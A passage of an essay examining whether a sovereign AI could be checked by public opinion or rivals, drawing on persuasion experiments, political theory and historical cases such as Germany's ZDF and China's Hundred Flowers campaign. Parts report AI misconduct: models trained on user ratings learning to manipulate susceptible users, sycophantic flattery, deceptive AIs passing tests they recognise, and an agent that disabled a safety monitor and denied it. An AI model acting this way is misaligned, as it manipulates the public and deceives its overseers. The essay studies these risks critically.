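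The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, were paid to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers did worse than the debaters, trailing the AI by 5.9 points. In another experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

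The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. An AI limited to human speed and length only tied with debaters who had spent two sessions studying its methods. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted one. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and listeners mostly could not tell which claims were false.

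These results do not show that current AI could dominate opinion against a rival with equal access to the public. In the model of stubborn sources, if people talked equally often to an AI with a pull of 12.9 and a champion debater with a pull of 8.3, opinion would settle at 12.9/21.2, or about 61 per cent of the way from the debater's position to the AI's. But there are few champion debaters, and an AI can talk to everyone at once. If people talked to the AI ten times as often as to the debater, opinion would settle at 129/137.3, or about 94 per cent of the way.

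Other experiments find that AI can persuade people. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes a 2025 study in which chats of about six minutes moved support for American presidential candidates by nearly 4 points out of 100, even among people with strong party loyalties. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. The persuader may not need to know much about its audience, since Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that tailoring messages to individuals, or letting people discuss them with the AI, added little to the effect of one generic message.

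Truth offers only limited protection against manufactured consent. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the damage. But under a single authority, the only source of corrections might be the AI that misled people.

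### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most of these experiments measure the effect of a single conversation. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) argues that a few interactions are unlikely to change a strongly held view, so researchers may need to follow people for much longer.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) followed 3,160 people for eight weeks. Some used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

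Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument. This is reassuring about present-day chatbots, but a sovereign AI could start the conversation more easily. If it ran the schools, clinics and benefit offices, people would have to deal with it, and it could raise the future of the local court whenever it liked. It also would not need to be covert, since the residents' adviser argued openly for a year.

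The participants also kept talking to friends, reading news and hearing from politicians during the eight weeks. So did the people in the other experiments, before and after their conversations. None of these studies measures what an AI could do if it were nearly everyone's main source of information and nobody of similar ability contradicted it.

### Whether weak influence would be enough

In the model of stubborn sources, even a weak influence eventually prevails if it is constant and unopposed, so Premise 4 does not require an irresistible persuader. Suppose a covert adviser closes 1 per cent of the remaining distance between the public's view and its own every eight weeks, roughly the effect that Velez and colleagues found. Unopposed, it would close half the distance in under 11 years and nine-tenths in about 35.

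However, persuasion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned many of their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If it faded steadily over ten months, it lost a little over 4 per cent of its remaining strength each week. A covert adviser that gained about 0.13 per cent a week, and whose influence faded at that rate, would never get more than about 3 per cent of the way to its goal.

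How much a monopoly would change therefore depends on why the effect faded. Participants went back to friends and newspapers that had not been exposed to the AI's case, and these may have pulled them back to their old views. Under a monopoly, the friends would have talked to the same adviser, so this pull would weaken. If people instead forget arguments and return to their own settled attitudes, a monopoly would change much less. No experiment has separated the two explanations.

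Frequent, open persuasion could overcome even this second kind of fading. If each conversation closed 12.9 per cent of the remaining distance and the effect faded as before, one conversation a week would bring opinion about 77 per cent of the way to the adviser's position and hold it there. The true figure may be much lower, because later conversations would probably work less well than the first, but people already consult chatbots more than once a week.

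### Why people might resist

Evidence from outside the laboratory gives some grounds for doubt. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli looked for effects in the American elections of November 2026 and found little. One campaign reported that only 1.7 per cent of the voters its chatbots texted replied, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters texted. Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising and lost badly.

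The election result is weak evidence because Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and because many of the advertisements were videos rather than conversations. The low reply rate is more informative. Voters protected themselves mainly by not listening, which is harder when the persuader also handles their medical appointments.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) places current AI somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional when persuasion is defined more broadly to include building relationships and holding attention. Linch also suspects that experiments fail to bring out everything the models can do. A superintelligence would by assumption be much better than current systems, so their weaknesses are little evidence of the limits of its ability. They are better evidence about the audience, and show that winning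 an argument is only a small part of changing public opinion across a country.

People may also resist AI less than they resist one another. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. People might argue harder with an AI that had promised to obey their vote, and about something they cared about more than exercise.

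Warnings have had mixed results. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) suggests that a little teaching can help. Under a sovereign AI, somebody independent of it would have to do the teaching.

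### Experience, doubt and succession

Experience may be the hardest limit to remove, because people notice hunger and delay whatever anyone tells them. Working out who is to blame is harder, and Rost points out that a superintelligent authority could anticipate and influence the measures people use to judge it. For example, a sovereign AI might decide which towns try which kind of court, publish the waiting times and explain the differences. Residents could still check some of this by asking relatives in other towns.

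Private doubt would be a more fragile limit. In Kuran's model, one person's open objection can set off everyone else's. An authority that knew each person's threshold for speaking out could then keep them all quiet by winning over that one person. The secret police never knew this about a whole population, but an AI that talked to everyone daily might. An AI that sincerely wanted to follow public opinion could use the same knowledge to learn what people were afraid to say in public, which rulers such as the Shah never managed.

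Generational turnover works against the public when the ruler is an AI, because the AI could outlast everyone who remembered life before it. Stalin died while many Soviet citizens could still remember life before him. After about half a century under a sovereign AI, most adults would have grown up with it as their adviser. Beliefs that predate its rule, like those that helped some Germans reject Nazi radio, would survive mainly in families and books.

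The AI might still change. *Building Political Superintelligence* reports that AI agents drift from their initial preferences as they work, and that agents given repetitive, grinding tasks more often adopted the persona of aggrieved Marxists. But drift is a poor substitute for succession because it doesn't give the public a chance to choose something different. People could have that chance if they could replace the system with a new version, though they would probably ask the old version which replacement to choose.

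### Whether there will be one authority

A lasting monopoly may never form. Bostrom's view that a singleton is likely and Caplan's low estimate for a totalitarian world government are both informal guesses. Several companies in at least two countries now build advanced AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasive models from four of them. If none of their successors ever gains supreme authority, the world in premise 4 will never exist, though the argument would still be sound as a warning about it.

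Citizens might also have AI of their own. *Building Political Superintelligence* imagines giving each person a tireless delegate that follows council meetings, tracks what representatives do and flags decisions that affect them. This could restore some of people's ability to judge, which Rost expects them to lose. But AI is more centralised than the printing press was, because its makers can alter a model remotely after people come to rely on it. The essay asks whether a delegate would file a complaint against the company that runs it. A resident whose delegate ran on the sovereign AI's computers would have the same worry about its advice on the court.

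Several powerful AIs might instead share control, which would make premise 4 false as it stands. They could expose one another's errors, much as rival newspapers do. They could also all avoid some subjects, as Lindblom thought competing parties and businesses did. Five AIs that disagreed about local courts, taxes and foreign policy might all find it convenient for people to keep taking advice from AIs. None of them would gain by arguing that residents should decide these questions without consulting an AI.

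## Whether good motives would make rivals unnecessary

Dividing power among several AIs would serve little purpose if people could safely trust one of them with all of it. Madison designed his checks for rulers nobody could trust that far. In *The Federalist 51* he wrote that if angels governed people, "neither external nor internal controls on government would be necessary". A sovereign AI whose builders had managed to make it care about people might be close enough to an angel to make rivals unnecessary, because it would have no ambition for them to counteract.

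An AI with good motives would also have no reason to manufacture consent. If it wanted to know whether the local court served its residents well, talking them into an answer would spoil the evidence. It might instead influence them as a good teacher would, in a way that makes their approval better evidence. Premise 3 would then be false, since good motives would limit the AI without any rival.

### What rivals cost

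Competition can make advisers less honest. Suppose two advisers compete for the residents' votes, and the residents cannot check what either leaves out. If both are honest, each wins 50 per cent of the vote. If only one slants its advice, it wins by 70 to 30. Each does better by slanting, whatever the other does, so both slant. Each still wins 50 per cent, but the residents are worse informed. A single well-meaning adviser would not have this incentive. Rivals can also block useful decisions, and armed rivals can fight each other.

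In larger contests too, everyone would gain if all the parties stopped, but no party can safely stop alone. Besides arms races, Bostrom listed three dangers that a singleton might prevent: a race to colonise space that uses up the resources there, a small group turning a decisive technological lead against everyone else, and evolutionary pressures that lead to a dystopia. He also thought that a singleton need not behave like a large human bureaucracy and keep expanding its powers. A superintelligent one might be almost undetectable in daily life and do little more than guarantee security.

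This is a serious argument for a single authority over weapons, but a much weaker one for a single source of advice, because an authority can end an arms race without being the only adviser people have. But the two kinds of power may be hard to separate. Bostrom suggested that a singleton could also form if all advanced cultures came to accept the same values, and an adviser that everyone consulted would push them toward shared values.

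### Mistakes that good motives don't prevent

A well-meaning ruler can still be wrong. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility". He meant that people may feel sure of an opinion, but they assume infallibility when they settle the question for others without letting them hear the other side. He argued that we can act confidently on an opinion only when everyone is free to disprove it and nobody has succeeded. A benevolent sovereign need not silence anyone, but if it had no capable critics, its opinions would go largely untested.

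Mill was thinking of people with roughly similar abilities. Suppose instead that the AI is right about 99 per cent of yes-or-no questions and the residents about 70 per cent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 questions, the AI gets 10 wrong. The residents object to 7 of those answers, but also to 297 of its correct ones. When the two disagree, the AI is right about 98 per cent of the time, so an onlooker should nearly always side with it.

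The objections may still be worth hearing. If each one led to a pause, and a careful second look exposed any mistake, 304 pauses would prevent 7 mistakes. The pauses would be worthwhile if a mistake did more than about 43 times as much harm as a pause. Mistakenly closing a court that would be hard to rebuild might do that much harm, but a mistaken change to a bus timetable probably wouldn't.

A defender of the AI could answer that it would check its own work better than the residents could. It would probably catch its careless errors, but a flaw in how it reasons about courts could also affect how it checks that reasoning. The residents' objections help because the residents make different mistakes. If they had learned everything they knew about courts from the AI, they might share all 10 of its mistakes and object to none. So Mill's argument can hold despite a very large gap in ability,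 as long as the critics think independently.

The AI might also be mistaken about what matters, and greater intelligence would not necessarily correct this. An AI with slightly wrong values would pursue them sincerely and skilfully. Its builders might not notice, because they could have made the same mistake. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes the AI company Anthropic admitting that parts of its thinking about its model Claude may look "deeply wrong in retrospect".

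Another of Mill's arguments applies even to a ruler that is never wrong. He thought that people who never hear a true opinion contested come to hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". Residents who accepted the closure of their court only because the AI was always right could not explain why closing it was a good idea, or notice if the reasons later disappeared. A benevolent AI could partly solve this problem by teaching them the case against its own proposals.

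Mill weakened his own case by making an exception. He called despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided that it aimed to improve them and succeeded. The gap between people and a superintelligence might be wider than any he had in mind. But he worked for the East India Company, which ruled much of India, and his exception shows how easily a ruler can conclude that its subjects are not yet ready to disagree with it.

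### Steering people without meaning to

Any adviser has to decide which facts to mention first and how long to spend on each. Suppose these choices accidentally shift an adviser's listeners by about 5 percentage points in a random direction. With 100 independent advisers of equal reach, most of the shifts would cancel out, leaving a typical net effect of 5/√100, or half a point. A single adviser would shift everyone by the same 5 points, which could turn 48 per cent support for closing the court into 53 per cent. It could cancel out the effects of order by presenting the facts in a different random order to each resident, but that would not correct for facts it left out.

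Steering becomes more systematic if training rewards a system for people's approval. In the conspiracy-theory example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob rates his first exposure at −100 and, once it has turned him into a believer, each further exposure at +100. If leaving him alone earns nothing, the total reward for exposing him over n steps is

−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

Exposing Bob to conspiracy theories loses 100 over one step, breaks even over two and gains 800 over ten. A system that learned to maximise his ratings over ten steps would turn him into a conspiracy theorist without wishing to deceive him.

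Making the system short-sighted would protect Bob but could harm other people. Carroll and colleagues give the example of misleading headlines, which attract readers now but lose their trust later. Only a system that ignores the future would show such headlines.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight definitions of what an AI should aim for, including people's initial preferences, their final preferences, and the kind of idealised preferences Yudkowsky proposed. Each either rewards influence that people might not want or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. The most cautious definition lets the AI act only if every version of a person that could result would find the outcome at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. An AI that could make the residents love or hate their court could then neither strengthen it nor close it, because residents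 who hated the court would object to strengthening it and residents who loved it would object to closing it.

Doing nothing also has no clear meaning for an AI that already runs most of the world. Carroll and colleagues measure influence by comparing how a person's preferences change with the system to how they would have changed without it. After a generation under a sovereign AI, nobody would know what people would have wanted without it.

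Later experiments suggest this danger is real. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others properly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model flattered users too much. The company later said training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem.

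One answer is to train a sovereign AI on something other than approval. Another is that people can influence one another acceptably without an exact theory of how, and Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI could too. But a sovereign AI with a bad habit would affect everyone, while a teacher with the same habit affects a few hundred pupils, who also have other teachers.

### Checking that the motives are good

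People would also need to know that the AI's motives were good. An AI that wanted power could behave well until it had secured that power, and its record up to then would look just like a well-meaning AI's.

Suppose people run 100 tests that a well-meaning AI always passes. If a deceptive AI had a 5 per cent chance of failing each test, it would have only a 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent, chance of passing them all, so a perfect record would be strong evidence of good motives. But if a deceptive AI could recognise the tests, it would pass them all, and a perfect record would not be evidence of good motives. A sovereign AI might design the tests itself, teach the examiners and explain the results to everyone else.

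Asking the AI about its motives would not settle the matter either. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had disabled a safety monitor and later denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The company could contradict the agent because it had other evidence, which people who relied on the agent for all their information would have lacked.

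Patients trust doctors without being able to see into their minds, but they can get a second opinion, and other people keep records of which treatments work. A better argument for trusting the AI is that people could examine it before giving it power, while independent laboratories still existed to study how it worked. They might learn a great deal if they could understand what they found. But they would be checking one system at one time, and the AI might change later. Bostrom thought that surveillance and mind control could make a singleton permanent, so a mistake in the examination might be impossible to undo.

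### Power used well

Pettit's theory of freedom suggests that even perfect motives, reliably verified, would not be enough. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argued that a person is unfree when someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere in her choices, whether or not they use it. He later illustrated this with Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald adores his wife, Nora, and lets her do almost anything she likes. But the law and customs of the time would let him stop her, so her freedom to choose lasts only as long as he is willing.

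Interference is not domination if the person affected controls it. In another of Pettit's examples, someone who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on a day's notice. The friend interferes with her choices, but on terms she set. A sovereign AI that overruled a town would be like this friend if the residents could end the arrangement. Otherwise, it would be like Torvald.

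Matthew Kramer, a legal philosopher who disagrees with Pettit, imagines a gentle giant who could subjugate his neighbours but would rather live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks it odd to call the neighbours unfree, because in his view their freedom depends on how likely the giant is to interfere. The example is persuasive partly because the giant keeps away from everyone, whereas a sovereign AI would make decisions that affect people every day.

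Someone could accept that a benevolent AI dominates people and still prefer it to a nuclear war, so Pettit's argument doesn't show that such an AI would be bad overall. It does show that good motives can restore the value of people's approval as evidence but not as permission. If the AI used its influence only to help people judge well, their votes could be excellent evidence about the court. But if it could have obtained the opposite vote just as easily, it would still in effect be giving itself permission, by the condition drawn from Ingham.

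### Dahl on guardians

Proposals for rule by those who supposedly know best what is good for everyone are at least as old as Plato's philosopher-kings. Dahl (1989), in *Democracy and its critics*, calls such rule guardianship and treats it as democracy's most formidable rival. In an essay adapted from his earlier book on nuclear weapons, which seem to demand expert control, Dahl argues that guardians would need to know what is morally right, know how to achieve it in practice, and be virtuous enough to pursue it.

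Not all of his arguments against guardianship depend on human failings.

| Dahl's argument | Does it depend on failings in the guardians? | Force against a well-meaning sovereign AI |
|---|---|---|
| Power tends to corrupt those who hold it | Yes | Little, if its motives are good and stay good |
| Experts know their own fields but not how to weigh them all together | Yes | Little, since one system could master many fields |
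| Rulers who claimed to be guardians have a poor record | Yes | Weak evidence about a machine |
| Somebody has to identify the guardians | No | Strong, since the limits are those of the people choosing |
| Policies involve risks and trade-offs that no science can settle | No | Strong, unless there is one right answer that it can find |
| People develop by governing themselves | No | Strong, however well it rules |

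Suppose closing the court gives the residents a 90 per cent chance of faster justice and a 10 per cent chance of having no working court for years. The AI may know these probabilities exactly, but whether the gamble is worth taking depends on how much the residents mind the bad outcome. The AI could ask them about their attitude to risk, but their answers would partly reflect its own advice about what to fear.

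Dahl accepted reliance on experts, but he distinguished delegating a decision from giving up the final say. A patient may follow her doctor's instructions without understanding them, yet she keeps the right to change doctors. People under a sovereign AI they could not dismiss would no longer have the final say.

Dahl's concern for self-development was a change from his early work. According to *Robert Dahl, A Preface to Democratic Theory*, his 1956 defence of polyarchy aimed only to prevent unchecked power, not to develop people's capacities to the fullest. A purely defensive case for democracy is more vulnerable to the angels argument. Bagg makes such a case in *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, arguing that democratic institutions are the least likely to let one group capture them for its own benefit. If nobody could capture a sovereign AI, this advantage would disappear. But whoever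 built the AI would have had a chance to capture it before anyone else could object.

Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, argues that Dahl's arguments fail even against human guardians. Shaveko rejects Dahl's claims that an elite would not act on moral truth without popular control, and that only the people can say who belongs to an elite. Shaveko also argues that some people have more of the virtues and skills needed to govern than others, and that this calls universal suffrage into question. A superintelligence would have a stronger claim to rule on these grounds than any human elite. But that claim rests on how well it would govern, so it does not answer Pettit's objection or Dahl's point that people develop by governing themselves.

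### The rules developers write

Companies that build advanced AI already publish the motives they want it to have. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of them, human agency, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Under the spec, models should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular point of view, and should not guess at what people want to hear.

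Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants, or "what future society should choose". A model may point out something that could change a user's mind, but it must not treat a decision it predicts she will make as one she has already made. That comes close to rejecting Yudkowsky's proposal, which relies on such predictions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously, so a model that kept to this would not be a sovereign.

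Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to encourage independent thinking and to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all in one direction could affect a whole society. Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It argues that people who seized power in the past needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and it wants Claude's refusals to provide a similar check. It says that giving AIs irrevocable, high-stakes power calls for extreme caution, and it wants to avoid such decisions for now wherever possible.

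Rules like these could replace some of the human officials who might have refused an order. They should make deliberate manipulation less common but would do less to prevent accidental influence. OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, told models to avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda, but an adviser with no agenda can still shift opinion through what it chooses to emphasize.

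A written rule is also no proof that a model follows it. According to Constantin, OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour may not always match its constitution, and that some specialised models do not fully fit the document.

These rules also leave power with the companies that write them. Anthropic expects to revise its constitution. Mowshowitz would like it to promise at least to consult the philosopher Amanda Askell and the latest version of Claude about every change, and to say publicly if it overrides either. This promise would make changes more visible, but Anthropic could still make them. Similarly, OpenAI has committed to opposing concentrated power, but heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* points out that OpenAI has itself become one of the most powerful companies in the industry.

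OpenAI relied on rivals when it wrote its rules. OpenAI (2025) ruled out using its models to manipulate people, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life, and Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision keeps these limits. But the 2025 version also gave businesses that build products on its models broad freedom to restrict what users can do. OpenAI trusted that any business that restricted its users too much would be "less competitive in an open market". Users of a sovereign AI would not have that protection, because they would have no competitor to turn to.

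## What makes a rival genuine: lessons from opposition that rulers created or funded

A sovereign AI might try to create the missing rivals itself. Premise 5 holds that no critic created by the AI could really limit it. Human governments have founded broadcasters, paid opposition leaders, reserved seats for losing parties and invited criticism. Some of these critics helped bring down governments, and others were sent to labour camps.

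### Five tests

Suppose the authority that wants to close the local court pays for an advocate to argue for keeping it. She is a genuine rival if she passes five tests.

1. The authority cannot appoint her, starve her of money or abolish her post. If it chose the advocate, it could choose a weak one, and if it could dismiss her, she would have most reason to hold back when her criticism mattered most.
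2. Her judgments and errors are her own. If she learned everything she knows about courts from the authority's adviser, she will sincerely repeat its mistakes.
3. She can reach the residents. CNN had little influence on regular Fox News viewers until someone paid them to watch it.
4. She is strong enough to be heard against the authority. In the model of stubborn sources, a much weaker critic prevents unanimity but still loses the vote.
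5. Something changes when she prevails. If the authority closes the court after residents have voted to keep it, her victory does them no good.

Dahl's test for independent sources, that no single group should control them, mostly concerns the first of these five, but a rival needs them all. To stop a serious mistake, the advocate must be free to speak, and she must notice the mistake, reach the residents and convince them. The authority must then accept the result. If each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time once the earlier ones have, she stops about 33 per cent of such mistakes (0.8^5), and she stops none if any step always fails.

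The table gives rough verdicts on five rivals that a ruling power created, paid for or invited.

| Rival | Secure from the authority | Own judgment | Reaches the audience | Strong enough | Something changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German public broadcasters | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes, through elections |
| Britain's Leader of the Opposition | Yes, in practice | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes, by taking office |
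| Singapore's guaranteed opposition members | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Rarely |
| East Germany's licensed parties | No | Hardly ever | Barely | No | No |
| Critics in China's Hundred Flowers campaign | No | Yes | For a few weeks | No | Yes, for the critics |

### A broadcaster the state must pay for but may not run

In 1961 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court stopped Chancellor Konrad Adenauer from starting a federally owned television company. The states then jointly founded ZDF, a national public broadcaster that competes with ARD, a network of mostly regional broadcasters.

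German law recognises two ways of giving the public a variety of opinions. Under external pluralism, variety comes from having many separate outlets, each free to take its own line, as newspapers do. This does little for someone who follows only one outlet. Under internal pluralism, a single broadcaster has to reflect the whole range of opinion in its programmes, and boards with members from many parts of society supervise it. This system depends heavily on who sits on the boards.

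Public broadcasters follow the internal model. In *Von Stoltenberg zur AfD in Sachsen-Anhalt*, Grimberg (2026) cites the media lawyer Hubertus Gersdorf, who explains that the law requires relatively little variety from private channels because the public ones exist. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 25 March 2014* (2014) justifies having both kinds on the grounds that competition for audiences and advertisers does not automatically produce the full range of opinion.

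The case began with a dispute over ZDF's editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender, who had a reputation for resisting political pressure. In 2009 the board that oversees ZDF's management refused to renew his contract. Roland Koch, a board member and the premier of the state of Hesse, led the opposition to him. Doerr recounts in *The Federal Constitutional Court's ZDF Ruling and Its Consequences* that the Green party wanted to challenge ZDF's rules in court but could not get the required support of a quarter of the federal parliament. The state governments of Rhineland-Palatinate and Hamburg then brought the case.

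ZDF's larger board, the Television Council, had 77 members. Governments, political parties and local authorities supplied 34 of them, or 44 per cent, and the state premiers picked another 16, so politicians filled or chose 50 seats. Electing ZDF's director general required three-fifths of the members, or 47 votes. The 34 state-linked members could together block any candidate, because the other 43 were too few to elect one.

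The court ruled that state-linked members may hold at most a third of the seats on either board or on its committees. It counted people sent by political parties as state-linked because parties compete for public office, but it did not count judges or university representatives. The states later cut the Television Council to 60 members, according to OBSERVACOM's *Public Media in Germany*. At most 20 can now be state-linked, so the other 40 have enough votes to elect a director general, which takes 36.

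The cap would achieve little if politicians could choose everyone else, so the court also barred governments from controlling the selection of the remaining members. Nobody may give board members instructions, and they can be dismissed only for an important reason. The law must also give newer and smaller groups a way onto the boards, so that the same large associations don't hold the seats for ever.

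One of the judges, Andreas Paulus, thought this was too weak and wanted members of governments off the boards almost entirely. He pointed out that all but one of the Television Council's members belonged to one of two party-aligned "circles of friends", which settled most questions before the official meetings. Paulus accepted that this might keep ZDF from favouring one party, but he didn't think it guaranteed any wider variety. Two evenly matched parties could still leave out whatever neither wanted to discuss, as Lindblom would have expected.

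### Starving and abolishing a broadcaster

German households pay for public broadcasting through a monthly fee. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Successful constitutional complaints regarding the First Amended State Media Treaty* (2021) describes three stages for setting the amount. The broadcasters report what they need, a commission checks their costs without judging the merits of their programmes, and the states decide. The states may depart from the commission's figure for reasons such as too great a burden on households, but not because they dislike the programmes.

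In 2020 every state except Saxony-Anhalt approved a rise from 17.50 to 18.36 euros. Its refusal blocked the increase nationwide until the court put it into effect in 2021.

Courts can be slow, though, so a government that cannot cut off a broadcaster's funding may still be able to keep it short of money for years. ARD and ZDF complained to the court again in late 2024, after the states had failed to approve a rise in the fee to 18.94 euros. SatelliFax's *Bericht* (2026) reports that the court has now postponed its decision for a second time, probably to early 2027, and the fee is still 18.36 euros.

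Saxony-Anhalt is now testing whether a state can get rid of its public broadcaster. The far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) won the state election in September 2026, and cancelling the broadcasting treaties is the first item in its 100-day programme, according to dpa-AFX's *Nach AfD-Wahlsieg* (2026). Its leading candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, accused parts of public broadcasting of spreading disinformation about the party. But a reform passed that spring requires the state parliament to consent to any cancellation. Böttner's *Später Sendeschluss* (2026) explains that the new government can no longer meet a parliamentary deadline this year.

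Cancelling the treaties might not end public broadcasting in the state. Gersdorf thinks the constitution guarantees its existence, so the old rules would stay in force, or the court would impose its own, until the state had a lawful replacement. But he notes that the court has never said exactly how much public broadcasting the constitution requires. States acting together could probably shrink it a great deal without breaking the law.

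### Paid to oppose

British politicians have spoken of "His Majesty's Opposition" since 1826, when John Cam Hobhouse used the phrase as a joke. In 1937 Parliament began paying the Leader of the Opposition £2,000 a year. Clement Attlee, the first to draw the salary, became prime minister eight years later.

The post goes to the leader of the largest party in the House of Commons that is not in government. Voters and party members therefore decide who holds it, and the prime minister has no say. The salary has less legal protection, because any parliamentary majority could repeal it. But governing parties have had little reason to, since they expect to need it themselves.

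Suppose paying the opposition a salary harms a party by 1 unit for each year it governs and benefits it by 3 units for each year it spends in opposition. A purely selfish party will keep paying the salary if it expects to be out of office more than a quarter of the time. A party that expected never to lose power would have no selfish reason to keep paying it, and neither would a singleton.

Singapore's People's Action Party, which has governed since 1959, changed the constitution in 1984 to guarantee some opposition in Parliament. If the opposition won too few seats, up to three of its defeated candidates could enter as non-constituency members. Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew said this would sharpen his own party's debating skills. The Straits Times (2016) listed proposals to raise the guaranteed minimum from nine opposition members to 12, and to give non-constituency members the same voting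 rights as elected members.

Non-constituency seats go to the losing candidates with the highest shares of the vote, according to the Parliament of Singapore's *Members of Parliament*, so the government cannot hand them to tame critics. But it has ways to remove critics who hold them. J. B. Jeyaretnam, a veteran opposition leader, lost his seat in 2001 when libel damages made him bankrupt.

The guarantee also weakens the reason to vote for the opposition. Parliament will contain 12 opposition members whether the opposition wins no seats or 12, so a voter who only wants the government to face some criticism can still vote for it. Low Thia Khiang, then leader of the opposition Workers' Party, compared the non-constituency members to duckweed, which floats on a pond without roots in the soil.

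His party still used the seats. Sylvia Lim entered Parliament as a non-constituency member in 2006, and in 2011 she and Low were on the team that won Aljunied, the opposition's first multi-member constituency. Her years in Parliament may have helped, though Low was already popular. In 2025 the Workers' Party won ten seats outright, and the guarantee added only two. A seat that gives its holder no power can still help her reach voters, who may later give her party power.

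### Licensed parties and invited critics

East Germany had five parties, but four of them, including a Christian Democratic party, accepted the leadership of the fifth, the communists. All five stood on a single list with the trade unions and other official organisations, and the communists decided how many seats each would get before anyone voted. In the parliament elected in 1986, each of the four smaller parties had 52 of the 500 seats.

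The Soviet occupiers of eastern Germany helped create two of the non-communist parties there in 1948 to draw support away from the others. The Christian Democrats had begun as an independent party, but the occupiers removed their leader, Jakob Kaiser, in 1947 after he resisted communist policy. East Germany's parliament voted unanimously on almost everything for the next four decades. In a rare exception in 1972, 14 Christian Democrats voted against legalising abortion. The law still passed easily, and the government could present the dissent as proof of tolerance.

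In late 1989 East Germany's Christian Democrats replaced their leader and left the communist-led alliance. They won about 41 per cent of the vote in the free election of March 1990, and their new leader, Lothar de Maizière, became prime minister. The party had kept its offices and much of its membership, so these can't explain why it had been so docile before. But Soviet troops now stayed in their barracks, voters had a real choice, and West Germany's governing Christian Democrats were campaigning for their eastern namesake. An empty opposition can apparently become a real one quickly if someone else removes the authority's hold on it.

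China's Hundred Flowers campaign shows the opposite danger, because its critics were sincere but unprotected. Mao Zedong encouraged people to criticize the Communist Party, with the slogan "let a hundred flowers bloom". Many hesitated at first, but in May 1957 professors, students and leaders of China's small licensed parties began to complain openly. Chu Anping, who edited a national newspaper, objected that the Party acted as if it owned the whole country.

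On 8 June the *People's Daily* attacked the critics. Later that month the authorities published a speech Mao had given in February inviting criticism. Mao had added six standards to the printed version for telling acceptable criticism from "poisonous weeds", so critics who had relied on the original invitation could not have known where the limits were. The authorities went on to label at least half a million people "rightists", and sent many of them to labour camps.

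Historians disagree about whether Mao meant to trap his critics from the start or changed his mind when the criticism went further than he expected. The critics could not tell either when they had to decide whether to speak. Even a sincere invitation would have protected them no better than a trap, because only Mao could enforce it.

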